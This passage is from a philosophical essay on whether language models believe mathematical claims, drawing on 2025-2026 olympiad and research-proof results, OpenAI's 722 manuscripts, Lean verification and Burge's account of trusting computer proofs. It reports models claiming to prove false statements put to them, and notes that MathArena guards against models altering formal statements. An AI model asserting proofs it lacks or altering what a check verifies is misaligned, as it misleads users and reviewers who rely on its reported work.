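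Newer models have improved unevenly. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a model-testing platform run by researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT. One of its tests uses 87 false statements based on research papers from February to April 2026. GPT-5.5 avoided claiming a proof in 71.7 percent of cases, compared with 37.7 percent for GPT-5.4, 16.2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 4.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. These statements are harder than those in *BrokenMath*, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable.

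### Olympiad proofs from 2025 to 2026

Models became much better at proving true theorems over the same period. In March 2025, the best available model scored just below 5 percent on the six problems of the USA Mathematical Olympiad. Many of these models were already good at contests that require only a numerical answer, where a lucky or poorly justified answer earns as much credit as a well-justified one. On the International Mathematical Olympiad that July, *MathArena* (2025) reports scores below 40 percent for the models it tested, while OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had reached the gold-medal level. That model gave no answer to the sixth problem, which members of the OpenAI team, in an interview with Scientific American, presented as progress against the tendency to make things up.

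*Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 95.2 percent on the 2026 USAMO and GPT-5.5 98.2 percent. A jury of three models graded the solutions, and people then reviewed every one. The jury's scores were within a point of the final scores for the three models compared in detail, but some individual judges were too generous. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview would have scored Claude Opus 4.6 at 66.1 percent, whereas the human reviewers gave it 47 percent. In a separate test on the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, the official jury gave a DeepSeek system 86 percent, which would have placed it among the top three human participants.

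The rise from 5 to 98 percent is too large to be explained by the small number of problems in each contest or by some years being easier than others. Because the problems were new, the result also counts against the idea that models only retrieve proofs. It is strong evidence of an ability to make long chains of inferences, which Burge associates with propositional structure.

GPT-5.4 proved nearly everything on the olympiad, yet it also claimed to prove most of the false research statements. Proving true statements and rejecting false ones are evidently different skills. Olympiad graders don't find out whether a contestant would also have claimed to prove the opposite if asked, though they can usually assume that a human would not.

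### Research mathematics in 2026

Open problems have no answer key, so experts have to check each proof themselves. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians released the First Proof challenge, a set of ten minor theorems from their own research. Scientific American reported that no language model came close to solving them all. OpenAI tried all ten with an internal model and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

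A second batch of problems followed in June. According to Nature, it was the first test to combine research-level problems that were absent from the training data with formal grading by mathematicians. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* called the models useful but deeply flawed assistants.

In May, OpenAI shared a disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August. On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The manuscripts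 include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew the three papers less than 24 hours after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two others that depended on it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts to fix problems with proofs, hypotheses and citations. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI as saying that an internal audit found the faults and that the company had released about half of the results without full verification.

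Experts had barely started checking the other papers, so three withdrawals out of 722 don't show that the error rate is low. In the days after the release, a panel of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted had not endorsed the findings. Some manuscripts may also be hard to check. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) relays an article by Melissa Lee, whose senior colleague found one paper so unclear that he would have rejected it as a journal referee. Lee also showed one of the major results to GPT-5.6 Sol, whose response described it as a serious hallucination. A chatbot's assessment is weak evidence against a proof, but this one shows how widely two models may differ on which results to accept.

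If most of the results hold up, they will be further evidence that the model can reach conclusions by reasoning that nobody has reached before. The corrections are less informative about belief, because it was OpenAI that withdrew the three papers. Their withdrawal doesn't show that the model would have given up the conclusions that depended on the sign error if it had been shown the error.

### What a proof checker certifies

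OpenAI published many of the proofs in a form that a computer can check. Lean, the program it used, is a language for stating theorems and proofs so precisely that a machine can verify each step. In Lean, the claim about 91 and its proof fit on one line:

```
theorem ninety_one : ¬ Nat.Prime 91 := by norm_num
```

The part before ":=" states that 91 is not prime ("¬" means "not"). The part after it calls a routine named "norm_num", which looks for a proof and passes any it finds to Lean's kernel. The kernel is a relatively small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from Lean's rules. It applies the same check whether the proof came from a mathematician, a language model or a random search.

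An author can skip a step in a proof by writing "sorry", which Lean allows but flags. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean files for OpenAI's ten August results contained no "sorry". This is much better evidence that the proofs are correct than anything the model could have written about its confidence.

Still, Lean certifies only that a formal statement follows from its axioms and definitions, so someone has to check that the statement means what was intended. For example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, which can't be negative. A person who forgot this could write a valid proof of the wrong theorem. MathArena's Lean test addresses part of this problem by having an expert check each formal statement and using a separate tool to prevent models from changing its meaning. GPT-5.5 proved only 17.1 percent of 41 research-level statements under these conditions, although it answered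 74.1 percent of research questions that asked for a final result.

A certificate also doesn't show that whatever produced the proof believes the theorem. "norm_num" produces a correct proof that 91 is not prime, and few people would attribute the belief to it. A model's response to Lean is better evidence of belief. If Lean rejects a step and the model finds the faulty assumption, repairs it and changes the other parts of the proof that relied on it, the model is treating its claims as connected. If it keeps trying small variations until one passes, the final certificate is just as good, but there is less reason to attribute a belief.

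### Burge on relying on a computer's results

People often accept mathematical results from computers without being able to check them by hand. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to work through more than a thousand cases in their proof that four colors are enough for any flat map if neighboring regions must differ. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this made the theorem an empirical result, since accepting it meant trusting a machine. Burge disagreed in "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998).

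Burge's argument extends his account of how people learn from one another. He holds that someone who understands a message presented as true is entitled to accept it, unless there are reasons not to. This entitlement doesn't depend on observations of the source's past reliability. A person has to see or hear the message, but on Burge's view perception in this case only gives access to the content and doesn't justify believing it. Someone can therefore know a theorem a priori by relying on a computer's output.

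The entitlement holds because intelligible messages normally come from a rational source, or from something that serves reason as memory does. Relying on a computer's result therefore presupposes that reason was involved somewhere in producing it. Burge even argues that understanding an apparent message gives people some a priori entitlement to believe in other minds, though evidence can override it.

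The mind involved can be the designer's rather than the computer's. Appel and Haken's program checked its cases by a method people had designed, and a calculator follows rules engineers built into it. We can accept "91 is not prime" from either kind of system without supposing that it believes anything.

The source of reason in a language model's proof is harder to identify, because nobody designed the particular method the model used to find it. Human reason still contributed, since people wrote the proofs the model learned from and chose what its training would reward. This weakens a possible argument that the reasoning must be the model's own because it is nobody else's. Burge's argument doesn't depend on how much of the credit belongs to the model.

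The entitlement also disappears when there is good reason for doubt. GPT-5 attempted proofs of 29 percent of the false statements in *BrokenMath*, and a reader who knows this has good reason to doubt at least the proofs that a user requested. A Lean certificate can remove much of the doubt, because the reader then relies on a checker whose rules people wrote and understand.

### Do necessary truths make belief too easy?

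Someone might object that this care is unnecessary because mathematical beliefs are trivially easy to have. Lewis and Robert Stalnaker took the content of a belief to be the set of possible situations in which it is true. "91 is not prime" and "2 + 2 = 4" are both true in every possible situation, so on this view they have the same content, and anyone who believes one believes the other. A model with a single true mathematical belief would then believe every correct theorem in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts.

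The principle of charity seems to make the problem worse. Attributing belief in a necessary truth to a model never makes the model wrong, so apparently nothing stops an interpreter from attributing belief in all of them.

Stalnaker himself responded that people who wonder about mathematics are often wondering what a sentence expresses. Someone who doesn't know whether 91 is prime doesn't know whether the sentence "91 is prime" expresses a truth, which is a contingent fact about language. This account allows for mathematical ignorance, but it turns many beliefs about numbers into beliefs about sentences. People who suspect that language models think only about numerals would welcome this result, but it applies equally to mathematicians.

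A better response is to distinguish beliefs by their structure, as Burge does, and to attribute them on the basis of errors, corrections and inferences. Although 91 is necessarily composite, a thinker could easily have treated it as prime, and we can describe what would change if they had.

Suppose a model tests for primes with Fermat's little theorem. If *p* is prime and does not divide *a*, then dividing *a*^(*p* − 1) by *p* leaves a remainder of 1. The model tries *a* = 3 and finds that 3⁹⁰ divided by 91 leaves a remainder of 1 (because 3⁶ = 729 = 8 × 91 + 1, and 90 is a multiple of 6). It concludes that 91 is prime. A user then points out that 2⁹⁰ divided by 91 leaves a remainder of 64.

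If the model understands the situation, it should replace "prime" with "not prime" and also give up its assumption that every number that passes the test with 3 is prime. It should keep Fermat's theorem, which is true. It should also reconsider other numbers that it accepted for the same reason, such as 121, which passes the test with 3 but equals 11 × 11. None of these changes would make sense for a thinker who had only discovered that 2 + 2 = 4. The two beliefs affect a thinker's reasoning differently, even though neither could have been false.

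The principle of charity doesn't justify attributing beliefs to a system just because some of its answers are correct. A system that prints "not prime" for every number is right about 91 and 121 but wrong about 97, which is prime. We can explain its output by saying that it always prints the same words, and attributing beliefs about primes to it would add nothing to that explanation. The behavior of a model that accepted good corrections and resisted bad ones would be much harder to explain without such beliefs.

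Many models fail these conditions when a user asks them to prove something false, and they fail most often on problems they can't solve. A model can meet the conditions for one claim and not for another, so it could believe that 91 is not prime but have no belief about a theorem it has just claimed to prove.
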